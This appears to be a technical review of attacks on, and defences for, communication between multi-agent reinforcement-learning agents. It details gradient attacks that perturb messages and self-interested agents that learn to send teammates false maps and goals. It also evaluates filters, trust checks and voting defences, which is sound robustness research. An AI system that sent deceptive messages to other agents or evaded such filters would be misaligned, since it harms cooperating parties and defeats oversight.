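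Using old messages is reasonable if messages change little from one step to the next and the network responds smoothly to them. Ma and Li assume that the action probabilities change by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new messages.

The printed formula for the second step seems to lack a minus sign. The attack is meant to minimise a cost function, the logarithm of the preferred action's probability, but the printed update follows the gradient upwards and would make that action more likely. Since the attack worked, the error is presumably only in the formula.

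The stand-in is likely to resemble the real victims because Ma and Li's agents share one set of network parameters. However, it sees a different part of the environment, so a change that would turn the attacker's agent away from its best action may not mislead a teammate.

Ma and Li tested the attack on one small task where two CommNet agents try to reach a stationary prey on a 3×3 grid. One agent was malicious, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.3. Over five runs, the team's win rate fell from 100% to 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A reward-trained attacker like that of Xue and colleagues, under the same kind of limit, reduced the win rate only to 98.0%.

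This is decent evidence that knowing one agent's network helps a lot when the changes must be small. It does not show which method is better in general, because Xue and colleagues' original attacker could make changes of almost any size. The test also strongly favours the attacker, which makes up half the team and sends the only message its victim receives. Ma and Li report no test with random changes of the same size.

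The test does not evaluate the averaging step, because with two agents the attacker receives only one message and has only one candidate change. A larger CommNet team would not evaluate it either if receivers take a plain average of messages once per step, because every incoming message would then have the same gradient and all the candidates would be identical. Averaging the candidates would matter with TarMAC, where attention weights differ between senders.

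### Choosing which wrong action to cause

Ma and Li's attacker tries only to make the preferred action less likely. Standen and colleagues call this the untargeted loss and object that a trained agent often has several good options, so steering it away from the best one may do the team very little harm. Their attacker has the full network and alters messages in transit to a single victim. Their agents choose actions by Q-value.

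Suppose the victim has three actions worth 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The attacker turns these values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives 52.0%, 47.0% and 1.0%. The untargeted loss is

$$L_u = -\log \frac{e^{\max Q}}{\sum_a e^{Q(a)}}$$

and the attacker raises it by lowering the first probability. The gradient of this loss pushes the value of the second action up about 50 times as strongly as the value of the third. The victim will most likely switch to the second action, which costs the team 0.1 if the values are accurate.

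Pattanaik and colleagues had made a similar objection about attacks on a single agent's observations. Lowering the probability of the best action need not raise the probability of the worst one, so they used a loss that targets the worst action directly. Standen and colleagues' **maximum loss** follows the same idea. In the example, it targets the third action, which would cause a drop in value of 4.0. Standen and colleagues expect it to succeed less often, because a large gap in value is harder to close with a small change. It can still be the better choice, because even if it succeeded only once in ten attempts, the average drop would be 0.4, four times what an untargeted attack would achieve by causing the second action every time.

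Their **weighted loss** is a compromise. It raises the log-probability of every alternative, weighted by how much that alternative would cost:

$$L_w = \sum_a \frac{Q_{\text{diff}}(a)}{\sum_b Q_{\text{diff}}(b)} \log \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}, \qquad Q_{\text{diff}}(a) = \max Q - Q(a)$$

The three costs are 0, 0.1 and 4.0, so the second action gets about 2% of the weight and the third about 98%. When one alternative is much worse than the others, as here, the weighted loss is almost the same as the maximum loss. The two differ more when several alternatives are about equally bad, because the weighted loss accepts any of them.

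The maximum loss has a problem in print. Standen and colleagues describe it as maximising the probability of the action that originally had the lowest value. If that action is $a_w$, the description gives the first formula below, but the paper prints the second:

$$\log \frac{e^{Q(a_w)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(a)}} \qquad\qquad \log \frac{e^{\max Q_{\text{diff}}}}{\sum_a e^{Q(a)}}$$

In the example, the numerator should be $e^{1.0}$, but the printed formula gives $e^{4.0}$. If a false message raised the worst action's value from 1.0 to 2.0, the loss as described would rise from −4.65 to −3.67, as an attacker would want, but the printed loss would fall from −1.65 to −2.67. So an attacker that maximised the printed formula would push the victim away from its worst action.

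The shorter version that Standen and colleagues published at AAMAS in 2026 contains the same formula. The experiments fit the description better than the formula does. In the large Traffic Junction, where a car can only stop or go, the attack with this loss changed the victim's action in 99% of attacked steps. It is therefore probable that the code pushes in the intended direction and the formula is a misprint. The discussion of results below assumes this.

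In an older approach described by Standen and colleagues, the attacker first uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions would hurt the team most, then uses gradients to make the victim take them. This approach doesn't rely on the victim's own estimates of its actions, but it requires the long training that gradient attacks were meant to avoid.

### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

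An attacker that wants to stay hidden will change few messages at few time steps. Standen and colleagues use the gradient to choose them. For each message that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$, they add up the absolute slopes of the loss over the message's components:

$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|$$

A high score means that small changes to this message would have a large effect on the loss. The attacker makes three decisions with these scores:

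- **Message:** for each agent, it takes the incoming messages with the highest scores, up to the number it may change.
- **Victim:** it adds up the scores of those messages for each agent and attacks the agent with the highest total.
- **Moment:** it attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the attacker may change one message. Agent 1 receives two messages with slopes (0.2, −0.1) and (1.5, −0.5), which score 0.3 and 2.0. The highest score among messages to other agents is 1.2. The attacker therefore alters the second message to agent 1, provided the threshold is below 2.0.

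If each component can move by at most $\varepsilon$, one FGSM step in a linear model would raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the score. Standen and colleagues instead limit the $L^2$ distance, for which the matching score would be the length of the gradient vector. The sum of absolute slopes gives more weight to messages with many modest slopes than to those with one steep slope, so it may not always pick the best target within their limit.

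Standen and colleagues compared this method with six timing rules from earlier work on single agents. Each rule computes a quantity from the Q-values, such as the gap between the best and worst actions, and triggers an attack when that quantity passes a threshold. The baseline attacks used these rules to choose the victim and the moment, picked messages at random, and computed the changes to them with PGD and the untargeted loss. They grouped the results by the share of time steps attacked (around 25%, 50% or 75%), which gave 30 scenarios across five tasks and two communication methods.

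### What the attacks cost each team

The table shows total reward when the attacker attacked about half of the steps, using the maximum loss and the gradient scores. Higher reward is better.

| Task | Observation sharing, no attack | Observation sharing, attacked | RIAL, no attack | RIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Predator-Prey, grid | 42.4 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
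| Predator-Prey, diagonal | 35.6 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Traffic Junction, small | −1.33 | −9.82 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Traffic Junction, large | −28.2 | −218.4 | −25.8 | −24.9 |

Teams that shared observations suffered most in the large junction, which has up to 20 cars. Collisions rose from 0.14 per episode to about 18, accounting for about 180 of the points lost. No reward-trained attack on TarMAC in Xue and colleagues' Traffic Junction experiments did nearly as much damage, although the attacker there had no access to the victims' networks and controlled only one sender.

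The attacks hardly affected RIAL teams in Traffic Junction or in Predator-Prey on the grid, but in the navigation task the teams lost about two thirds of their reward when the attacker struck at half of the steps. One of the baseline attacks reduced their reward to roughly zero when it struck at three quarters of the steps.

The method of Standen and colleagues had the greatest impact in half of the 30 scenarios, where it improved on the baselines by a mean of 42%. Their ranking of messages did at least as well as random choice in 29 scenarios, but the gain was often small. In the large junction, with the maximum loss and half of the steps attacked, reward was −218.4 with ranked messages and −227.7 with random ones. The choice of loss mattered more, and the best loss depended on the task. In diagonal Predator-Prey with ranked messages, the weighted loss reduced reward to 21.7 and the untargeted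 loss only to 30.6. In the grid version, the untargeted loss was slightly better than the other two.

Traffic Junction with observation sharing is useful for separating the effects of loss and timing. Cars have only two actions, so making one less likely makes the other more likely, and all three losses push the victim in the same direction. In the large junction, however, the untargeted loss with ranked messages reduced reward only to −31.7 at the same attack rate.

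The timing rule probably explains the difference. With two actions, the slope of the untargeted loss with respect to the gap between their values equals the probability of the alternative action, which is 0.48 when the gap is 0.1 and 0.02 when the gap is 4. A rule that selects steps with steep slopes will therefore tend to pick moments when stopping and going have nearly equal values. With the maximum loss, the slopes at those gaps are 0.52 and 0.98, so the rule can still select the important decisions, where the gap is large. One baseline attack also used the untargeted loss but picked steps with a large gap, and it reduced reward to −188.7.

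### A changed action is not yet damage

At the small junction, an attack's effect on actions can differ greatly from its effect on reward. These figures are for agents that share observations, with about half of the steps attacked. The attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses which steps to attack.

| Rule for choosing the moment | Attacked steps where the action changed | Reward (−1.33 without attack) | Collisions per episode |
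|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of highest to lowest value | 100% | −1.54 | 0.01 |
| Skew of the values | 100% | −1.59 | 0.02 |
| Highest value | 91% | −4.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient score, maximum loss | 55% | −9.82 | 0.83 |
| Gap between highest and lowest value | 38% | −8.03 | 0.65 |

The two attacks that always changed the victim's action did almost no harm, while the attack with the lowest success rate did the second most harm. An evaluation that counted only changed actions would therefore rank these attacks in nearly the reverse order of the harm they did.

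The first rule probably fails because of its formula, $\max Q / (1 + \min Q)$. When values are positive, a large gap between actions gives a high ratio, so the rule selects important decisions. For values of 5 and 1 the ratio is 2.5, and for 5 and 4.9 it is about 0.8. Rewards in Traffic Junction are never positive, which can reverse this ranking. Values of −2 and −12 give about 0.2, and values of −2 and −2.1 give about 1.8. The attacker would then attack mostly when stopping and going are nearly equivalent, for example on an empty stretch of road, where changing the victim's action is easy but has no consequences.

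The team may recover even when the choice does matter. In diagonal Predator-Prey, the attack with the maximum loss targeted about three quarters of all steps and changed the RIAL victim's action in 54% of those steps. The team still caught as many prey as before, 4.08 against 4.07, but its reward dropped from 35.5 to 29.7. Standen and colleagues conclude that attacks on the RIAL teams in Predator-Prey and the small junction delayed success but did not prevent it.

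Some attacks increased the agents' reward. With observation sharing in the navigation task, reward rose from 1.56 to about 2 under several attacks on a quarter of the steps. For RIAL, attacks at the same rate raised it from 0.68 to as much as 1.38. Standen and colleagues attribute this to local optima, meaning that the agents had learned habits that were not the best available and the attacks happened to push them out of those habits.

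This undermines the assumption, behind both new losses, that the victim's Q-values are accurate. An agent with accurate values would never do better by taking an action it ranks lower. The drop of 4.0 in value in the earlier example is only the victim's estimate, and it also assumes that everyone acts normally afterwards. On poorly trained teams, the action an attacker tries to cause may be harmless or even useful, so a team that survives the attack does not necessarily have robust communication.

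### How much of RIAL's robustness comes from the budget

The perturbation budget may partly explain RIAL's low losses. Valid messages lie at least 2 apart, so a limit of 1 is too small to turn one into another. Starting from (1, 1), the attacker can get only as far as (1, 0), halfway to the nearest valid alternative. The victim's action changed in only 3% of attacked steps in the small junction and in almost none in the large one, as would be expected if most halfway messages still work like the originals.

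The same budget may let an attacker do much more when agents share observations. If an observation marks an occupied cell with 1 and an empty one with 0, a change of 1 is enough to erase a car. Standen and colleagues do not report the encoding, so this is only a possibility.

The role of the budget is an inference from the experimental settings, and other explanations are possible. A RIAL message carries only two bits, so agents may have learned to depend mostly on their own observations. Without the score of a team that cannot communicate, it is hard to tell whether the RIAL teams resisted the false messages or relied little on messages. The navigation results show that RIAL agents do respond to messages in at least one task.

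Testing an attack that replaces one valid message with another would distinguish between these explanations. If RIAL teams still held up against it, their robustness would be due to the way they communicate. Standen and colleagues do not test this attack, but they note that rounding incoming messages to valid ones would leave an attacker with no other option.

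## Self-interested agents that learn to mislead their team

The attackers described so far look for messages that lower the team's reward or change a victim's action. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) asked whether harmful messages can arise when the sender has no such aim. They trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with an agent that maximises only its own reward and kept the other members' policies fixed. The new agent learned both how to move and what to send, so this is not a message-only attack. In all three tasks, it learned messages that raised its own reward at its teammates' expense.

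### How an agent learns to steer its teammates

The team communicates through a graph neural network. The agents are the nodes of a graph, and a link joins any two that are close enough to communicate. Each agent encodes its view of the grid as a vector and sends it to its neighbours, which pass on what they receive. If the rows of $X$ are the agents' messages and the matrix $S$ records the links, agent $i$ computes

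$$x'_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K} [S^k X]_i\, H^i_k$$

Here $[S^k X]_i$ is the weighted sum of the messages that reach agent $i$ over $k$ links, and $H^i_k$ is a learned matrix. Another network uses $x'_i$ to choose the agent's move. The weights in the sum depend on the links, not on the messages' content, so this step does not filter out false messages.

In ordinary policy-gradient learning, an agent makes its own action more likely if things then went better than expected. The self-interested agent $n$ does this for its teammates' actions too:

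$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j_{\theta^c \theta^n}(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\right]$$

The sum runs over the whole team. Agent $n$ can adjust only its own parameters $\theta^n$, because the cooperative parameters $\theta^c$ are fixed. $z$ is all the agents' observations, and the advantage $A^n$ counts only agent $n$'s own reward. A teammate's action probabilities depend on $\theta^n$ because the teammate acts on messages that $\theta^n$ helped to produce. If agent $n$ could not send messages, the derivative would be zero for every teammate, and only the term for its own action would remain.

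Suppose a teammate turns away from an unexplored corridor, and agent $n$ then explores it and earns 3 points more than expected. The teammate's term in the sum changes agent $n$'s messages to make the teammate more likely to turn away in similar situations. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard conditions, this gradient leads to a local maximum of agent $n$'s own expected return. Their proof treats the team as one joint policy that earns only agent $n$'s reward.

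Nobody rewards the agent for doing harm, but the training method gives it a direct way to learn manipulation. Computing the teammates' terms requires differentiating through their networks, which takes white-box knowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily a selfish agent would find manipulative messages by trial and error.

An older experiment suggests that robots can learn to mislead each other without gradients. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller evolved robots that searched for food and emitted blue light that other robots could see. The robots at first emitted light at random, but selection favoured those that revealed less about the food. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that by the end about a third of the robots were strongly drawn to the light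 and another third avoided it. However, suppressing a signal is simpler than sending a false map.

### Switching the messages on and off

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three grid tasks:

- **Coverage:** six agents explore a 24×24 grid in which 40% of the cells are obstacles. An agent earns 1 point for entering a cell that nobody has covered. Evaluation lasts 346 steps, the minimum a single agent would need to visit every free cell.
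- **Split coverage:** a wall with one opening divides the grid. All six agents start on the left, and only cells on the right earn points.
- **Path planning:** 16 agents move through a 12×12 warehouse. Each earns 1 point for every step it spends at its own goal, out of 50 steps. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and agents do not see each other's positions.

The table gives the mean return per agent over 100 episodes, with standard deviations. "On" and "off" refer to the self-interested agent's messages.

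| Task and agents | All cooperative | Selfish agent, on | Selfish agent, off | Team retrained, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, cooperative | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
| Coverage, self-interested | – | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Split coverage, cooperative | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| Split coverage, self-interested | – | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
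| Path planning, cooperative | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
| Path planning, self-interested | – | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Without messages, it earned less than its average teammate in every task. Its advantage came from its messages, and its selfish movement alone gained it little.

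The damage to the team was clearest in path planning. The cooperative agents earned a reward of 28.0 each when the selfish agent was silent, almost as much as in an entirely cooperative team, but only 8.9 when it sent messages. Agents in a cooperative team without communication earned 22.4 each, so the misled agents would have done far better with no channel.

Silencing the self-interested agent is an imperfect baseline because it also removes the honest messages that a loyal member would have sent. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, added the missing control on the coverage task by letting the self-interested agent send correct messages. The team performed about as well as when that agent was silent. They conclude that false messages caused most of the loss and that the agent's presence in the environment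 mattered much less.

The selfish agent's messages reduced the team's total reward in path planning but barely changed it in the two coverage tasks, a difference that can't be seen in the averages. In split coverage, the six agents together earned about 265 points whether the messages were on or off. The messages changed which agents covered the cells but not how many cells the team covered in the end. In ordinary coverage, the total was 332 with messages and 339 without. In path planning, the total fell from 438 to 171 with messages, as the selfish agent gained about 20 points and its 15 teammates together lost about 287.

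Final totals also don't show delays, which matter in exploration. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a similar selfish agent on the coverage task. After 58 steps, the team with the selfish agent had covered 44.5% of the free area, against 71.9% for a fully cooperative team. The false messages made exploration much slower, but after 345 steps the gap had narrowed to about 93% against 98%.

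The "all cooperative" figures for the two coverage tasks look too high. Six agents with 67.1 points each would have 403 points, but the grid has only about 346 free cells, and each should be rewarded only once. Dividing the team total by five agents instead of six would explain this, since five times 67.1 is 336 and five times 52.9 is 265, which match the other totals. If so, the true clean averages are about 56 and 44, and the drop from the clean team to the misled team is smaller than in the table. The comparison between messages on and off is unaffected.

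### What retraining the team achieved

Blumenkamp and Prorok then let the cooperative agents continue training alongside the selfish agent. The team recovered almost completely (last column of the table), and the selfish agent earned less reward than it had when silent, probably because it had learned movements that helped it only if its teammates were misled.

We can infer little from this result about a longer contest, because the selfish agent could not retrain in response. Xue and colleagues' attacker did so with some success. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave the case in which both sides keep learning to future work.

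### Decoding the messages

Blumenkamp and Prorok could not tell from a change in reward what the messages contained, so they trained an interpreter, a neural network that takes a message and reconstructs the observation behind it. They collected 50,000 training samples from the cooperative agents, where both the message and the true observation were known. Then they applied the interpreter to every agent's messages, including those of the selfish agent.

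The cooperative agents' decoded messages largely matched what those agents had observed, but the selfish agent's did not. Its messages decoded to a false map of the cells it had covered in the coverage tasks, and to a false goal in path planning. The interpreter's mean average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.82 for cooperative agents and 0.29 for the selfish agent in coverage, 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning.

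Low accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the messages were false, because the interpreter can decode only the cooperative agents' code and would also do badly on an honest message in a different code. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained another interpreter on the output of the graph neural network, which each agent computes by combining its messages, to reconstruct the agent's estimate of the area covered by the whole team. Those estimates were wrong when the selfish agent's messages were on, so its messages misled its teammates, whatever code it used.

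"Misleading" fits the evidence better than "lying", the term Blumenkamp and Prorok use. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. The experiment meets that definition, because the decoded content was false and the on/off test shows that the sender gained from it. In everyday use, lying also requires a speaker who knows the truth and intends someone to believe otherwise. The experiment didn't test for either. The agent's network receives the true observation, but training could have produced a useful false message without the network representing it as false.

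### When self-interest produces misleading messages

Blumenkamp and Prorok say that adversarial communication emerges when agents draw their rewards from a finite pool or compete for resources. Both coverage tasks fit the first condition, since each cell gives a reward only once. Path planning fits only the second, because agents need the same cells to reach their goals, but an agent that reaches its goal does not use up anyone else's reward. The second condition is broad and would include most groups of vehicles that share a road.

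Their best test of the condition removed the competition by putting the selfish agent in the left half of a divided grid and the cooperative agents in the right half, with the communication links still in place. The selfish agent learned to cover its own half, the others' return stayed level, and switching off its messages made no difference. When all the agents shared the right half, the messages made a significant difference.

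The gradient explains this result. If a teammate's action cannot affect agent $n$'s reward, that action is unrelated to $A^n$, and the teammate's term averages to zero. Training then doesn't push the messages to influence that teammate or to stay truthful. The test therefore shows that the messages were harmless, but it doesn't establish that they were truthful.

Misleading the team requires both competition and receivers that still act on the messages. After the team retrained, the cells were as scarce as before, but the selfish agent's messages no longer hurt the others.

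### Two ways to detect a selfish sender

Mitchell and colleagues try to detect false messages by comparing agents' reports. Agents standing side by side see much of the same area, so their reports should agree. If one reports a wall where its neighbour reports open floor, at least one of them is wrong. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at different places vary together, to learn how similar two reports should be given the agents' relative positions.

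For each sender, a receiver then compares three hypotheses:

- **Truth:** the report agrees with the other reports as well as the positions predict.
- **Plausible lie:** the report describes a realistic scene that has nothing to do with the sender's actual surroundings.
- **Implausible lie:** the report does not resemble any realistic scene.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the sender is truthful, and the receiver multiplies the message by this probability before adding it to the others. If the probability is 0.05, the sender has a twentieth of its usual influence.

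When the selfish agent had trained without the filter, adding it cut that agent's share of the free area from 43.1% to 13.6% and raised the team's coverage after 58 steps from 44.5% to 64.9%. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the selfish agent's own poor exploration. The filter lowered a cooperative team's coverage only slightly, from 71.9% to 70.4%. Replacing the sum of messages with their median lowered it to 50.9%, because the median also discarded most of the useful information.

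A selfish agent that trained with the filter active did better. It took 31.0% of the area, and the team covered 56.5% after 58 steps. With the filter switched off, the team covered 52.6% against the same agent, so the filter barely affected the messages the agent had learned to send. The filter still helped indirectly, since these messages did less harm than those of an agent that trained without it. An attacker could do more harm than this test showed, because the filter could compare messages from all agents during the attacker's training, but only from those in range during the test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the wider comparison made manipulation harder to learn.

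Piazza and Behzadan instead compare what an agent reports with what it does. Their method borrows from theory of mind, or reasoning about what another agent believes or wants. Each agent shares its observation in readable form, and a receiver runs that observation through its own network to estimate how good each action would be in the sender's place. If the sender's next action is much worse by this estimate than the best one available, the receiver counts the report as inconsistent and lowers its trust in the sender.

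For example, suppose a sender reports unexplored cells to its left, and the receiver values a move left at 2.0 and a move right at 0.5. If the sender moves right, the gap is 1.5, so with a threshold of 1 the receiver would trust the sender less. The method needs no extra training, but it assumes that the agents share a policy and can see each other's actions. It also relies on a third party to verify their locations.

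In the coverage task, this defence performed about as well as a filter that looks for unusual messages. After the cooperative agents retrained with the selfish agent present, their honest messages changed too, which made the filter ineffective. The trust method kept working, but it distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the selfish one. Piazza and Behzadan think the more complex filter by Mitchell and colleagues would fail in the same way, but this remains untested because their comparison used a simpler filter. They also did not train a selfish agent against their own defence.

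The two methods should catch different falsehoods. Comparing neighbouring reports is little use against a false goal, because no agent can observe another's goal. Checking actions might expose an agent that reports a goal to the north but keeps moving south. Neither group tested its method on path planning, where the misleading messages did the most damage.

Their experiments are also not fully independent replications. Mitchell and colleagues include both of the original paper's authors, and Piazza and Behzadan used its published code, with a team of five in training and four in testing. The experiments do show that the coverage result holds under changes to the network and team size.

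A later method makes agents depend less on messages. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, define misaligned communication as messages that harm the recipient's performance, whether or not anyone intends harm. During training, they penalise an agent for being in situations where a bad message could greatly harm its performance. In a Predator-Prey task with three predators on a 5×5 grid, agents trained without the penalty succeeded 100% of the time with cooperative messages, 84% with no messages and 0% in a competitive setting with messages on. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded every time in all three conditions. Agents can easily manage alone on such a small grid, so the same penalty could reduce performance much more in tasks where they need each other's information.

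## How far receivers can limit the damage

A false message harms a team only if a receiver acts on it. A receiver can therefore protect the team without knowing which agents are corrupted, as long as a few bad messages cannot decide its action. Sun and colleagues built the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) on this idea and proved guarantees for it. Unlike the filter that Xue and colleagues trained, AME works without recognising or repairing false messages.

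### Voting over subsets of messages

The agents train without attacks. At each step, an agent draws $k$ of its $N-1$ incoming messages at random and learns to act on those and its own history. It trains a single network and can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In deployment, the agent runs this network once on every subset of $k$ messages, and each run suggests an action. If the actions are discrete, the agent takes the one suggested most often. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration along two axes, it takes the median suggestion for each axis.

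A false message can influence only the subsets that contain it. Making the message more extreme does not give it more votes, but it would shift the receiver's input further under CommNet's plain averaging. The extra computation is modest in small teams. With ten agents and $k = 2$, each decision takes 36 runs of the network, one per subset.

### When clean subsets are in the majority

Suppose that up to $C$ of the messages are false. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that subsets without any false message make up more than half of all subsets:

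$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages. If two are false, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only honest messages. That is more than half, so the guarantee holds for subsets of size $k = 2$. With $k = 3$, only 20 of the 56 subsets contain only honest messages, so the guarantee fails. The table gives the counts for one, two and three false messages.

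| Messages per subset | All subsets | Clean, one false | Clean, two false | Clean, three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |

If 15 of 28 suggestions come from clean subsets, the other 13 are too few to move the median above or below all 15. On each axis, the agent's action therefore stays between the lowest and highest values from clean subsets. With a subset size of one, most subsets are clean whenever fewer than half of the messages are false.

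For discrete actions, the winning action must have more votes than there are contaminated subsets, so that at least one clean subset has voted for it. In the example with pairs, that means at least 14 of the 28 votes. The agent can check this at every step by counting votes, provided it has assumed a value for $C$.

### Attacks that the guarantee permits

An action suggested by one clean subset is not necessarily good. Suppose that 13 clean pairs vote for "go" and two vote for "stop". If the attacker turns all 13 contaminated pairs to "stop", that action wins by 15 votes to 13. The condition holds, even though the attacker has imposed an action that only a minority of clean pairs chose. This is difficult in practice, because in 12 of the 13 contaminated pairs the false message has to outweigh an honest one.

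The median has a similar weakness. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and eight clean pairs yield steering left (−1) while seven yield steering right (+1). If the attacker makes the other 13 yield going straight on (0), the median is 0 and the agent hits the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted range may contain unsafe actions but treat this as an extreme case. In their example, clean subsets yield driving at 40 or 50 mph, and any speed in between is safe. For robots that move around obstacles, a range that contains unsafe actions does not seem so unusual.

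The guarantees about reward are weaker than those about single actions. With discrete actions, if the conditions hold at every step, reward under attack cannot fall below the worst that the trained network could earn in a clean environment by acting on one random subset per step. That is little comfort if a few unlucky draws could ruin an episode. For continuous actions, the bound on the expected return $V$ is

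$$V_{\text{attacked}} \ge V_{\text{clean}} - \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\, \varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V_{\text{clean}}$ is the return of the network acting on random subsets without an attack, $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return any policy can have, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Within the range that clean subsets span, $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ limit how much the choice of action can change the immediate reward and the next-state probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_R = 0$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, the bound allows a loss of 99% of $V_{\max}$, so the evidence for AME's effect on reward is mostly experimental.

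### Tests with one to three false messages

Sun and colleagues used two main tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents search a plane for food of their own colour. An agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten its food, and loses 1 point if it touches poison. When it sees another agent's food, it tells that agent where the food is. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, and each buyer chooses a distributor at random at every step. The distributors share the demand they observe, and each loses reward when its stock does not match its demand.

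The experimenters wrote the message formats for both tasks. The agents' actions do not affect each other in either task, so these tests measure harm to the one agent that receives false messages, but not how its mistakes would spread through a team that has to coordinate.

The heuristic attack in FoodCollector randomly set each number in a message to −1 or 1. In InventoryManager, three heuristic attacks rearranged or altered true demand reports. One mirrored the figures around their mean, so that a report of (15, 9, 6), with a mean of 10, became (5, 11, 14). The altered report looks plausible but makes the most popular product seem the least popular.

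The learned attacker was trained with PPO, and its reward was the negative of the victim's. Sun and colleagues call it white-box because it has access to the victim's reward. But it computes its messages from its own observations, so it is closer to the black-box attacker of Xue and colleagues than to one that uses the victim's gradients.

Undefended agents lost much of their reward under attack. Against the learned attacker, they sometimes did worse than agents that never communicate. AME agents with $k = 2$ earned about as much with one or two false messages as with none. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applies, but AME agents still did clearly better than undefended agents. This pattern appeared in both tasks over five random seeds.

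Part of the protection comes from ignoring most messages at each step. Sun and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation because it runs the network only on randomly chosen subsets of the messages. With only one subset there is no vote, and the agent acts on two random messages. In FoodCollector with two false messages, both messages it uses are honest 54% of the time (15 of 28 possible pairs). This agent still earned much more reward under attack than an undefended one, though less than an agent that used every subset.

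Sampling reduces the computation but loses the firm guarantee. With five random pairs, there is a 57% chance that most are clean, so a 200-step episode will almost certainly include steps without protection. Sun and colleagues made the same criticism of an earlier subset method for image classifiers, whose probabilistic guarantee weakens over many decisions.

Another test of AME used learned messages, in a task where nine agents identify a handwritten digit together. Each agent sees a 5×5 patch of the image, can move for five steps and shares vectors of 32 numbers. A learned attack misled the undefended team but had little effect with AME. AME also worked when six of the eight incoming messages contained random values, although its guarantee covers only two. Random messages probably do less damage to a vote because they seldom support the same wrong action.

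### Why adversarial training did not help

Adversarial training, an alternative in which agents practise under attack, produced agents no more robust than undefended ones when Sun and colleagues tested it in FoodCollector. They alternated for ten rounds between training a pair of malicious senders against the agent and training the agent while those senders attacked.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the causes are the number of agents, uncertainty about which channels carry false messages, and the size of the changes. When any two of eight messages can take any legal value, training against a few learned attackers covers only a small part of the messages a new attacker might send. In FoodCollector, the experimenters also shuffled the messages, so the agent could not learn to discount a particular position in its input.

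This result may not hold for other tasks. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* found that adversarially trained agents finished faster than undefended TarMAC agents under strong attacks, and only slightly slower without attacks. The two papers used different tasks, networks and attacks, so it is hard to tell which of these led to the different results.

### Information that only one agent has

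AME assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the senders. This is reasonable if the attacker has to break into each agent separately. But if all agents run the same software, one security flaw could let the attacker take over most of the team at once.

Voting over subsets of messages also requires honest messages to contain overlapping information, so that different subsets of them suggest similar actions. Suppose that only one of an agent's eight teammates has seen its food. That teammate's message appears in 7 of the 28 possible pairs of messages, and the other 21 contain no information about the food. The vote can then discard the only useful message just as it would discard a false one.

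Smaller subsets make this problem worse because each suggestion is based on less information. If the subsets are pairs, no single run of the network can combine facts from three teammates. Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets improved reward when there was no attack but weakened the defence. They recommend the largest $k$ that satisfies the condition for continuous actions. Even in a team of 30 with three false messages, each subset would then contain only 5 of the 29 messages.

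Removing some false messages first would allow larger subsets. Sun and colleagues ran the network on each message alone and measured how far the suggested action was from the median. Over twenty episodes, two hacked agents stood out clearly from six honest ones. If the team of 30 could exclude one of its three false messages, the largest permitted subset would grow from 5 to 8. But an agent with unique and correct information would also stand out, and an attacker who knew the test could send less extreme messages.

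Later experiments differ on how much AME lowers performance when nobody attacks. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* reports that AME performs poorly without attacks on three tasks with five agents each. In Treasure Hunt, one of the tasks, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs the others to collect it, so each location comes from a single sender. When Song and colleagues added AME to MAIC, a communication method, the agents succeeded in only 5.3% and 3.6% of episodes in two versions of Hallway without any attack. They attribute this to every message in Hallway being essential.

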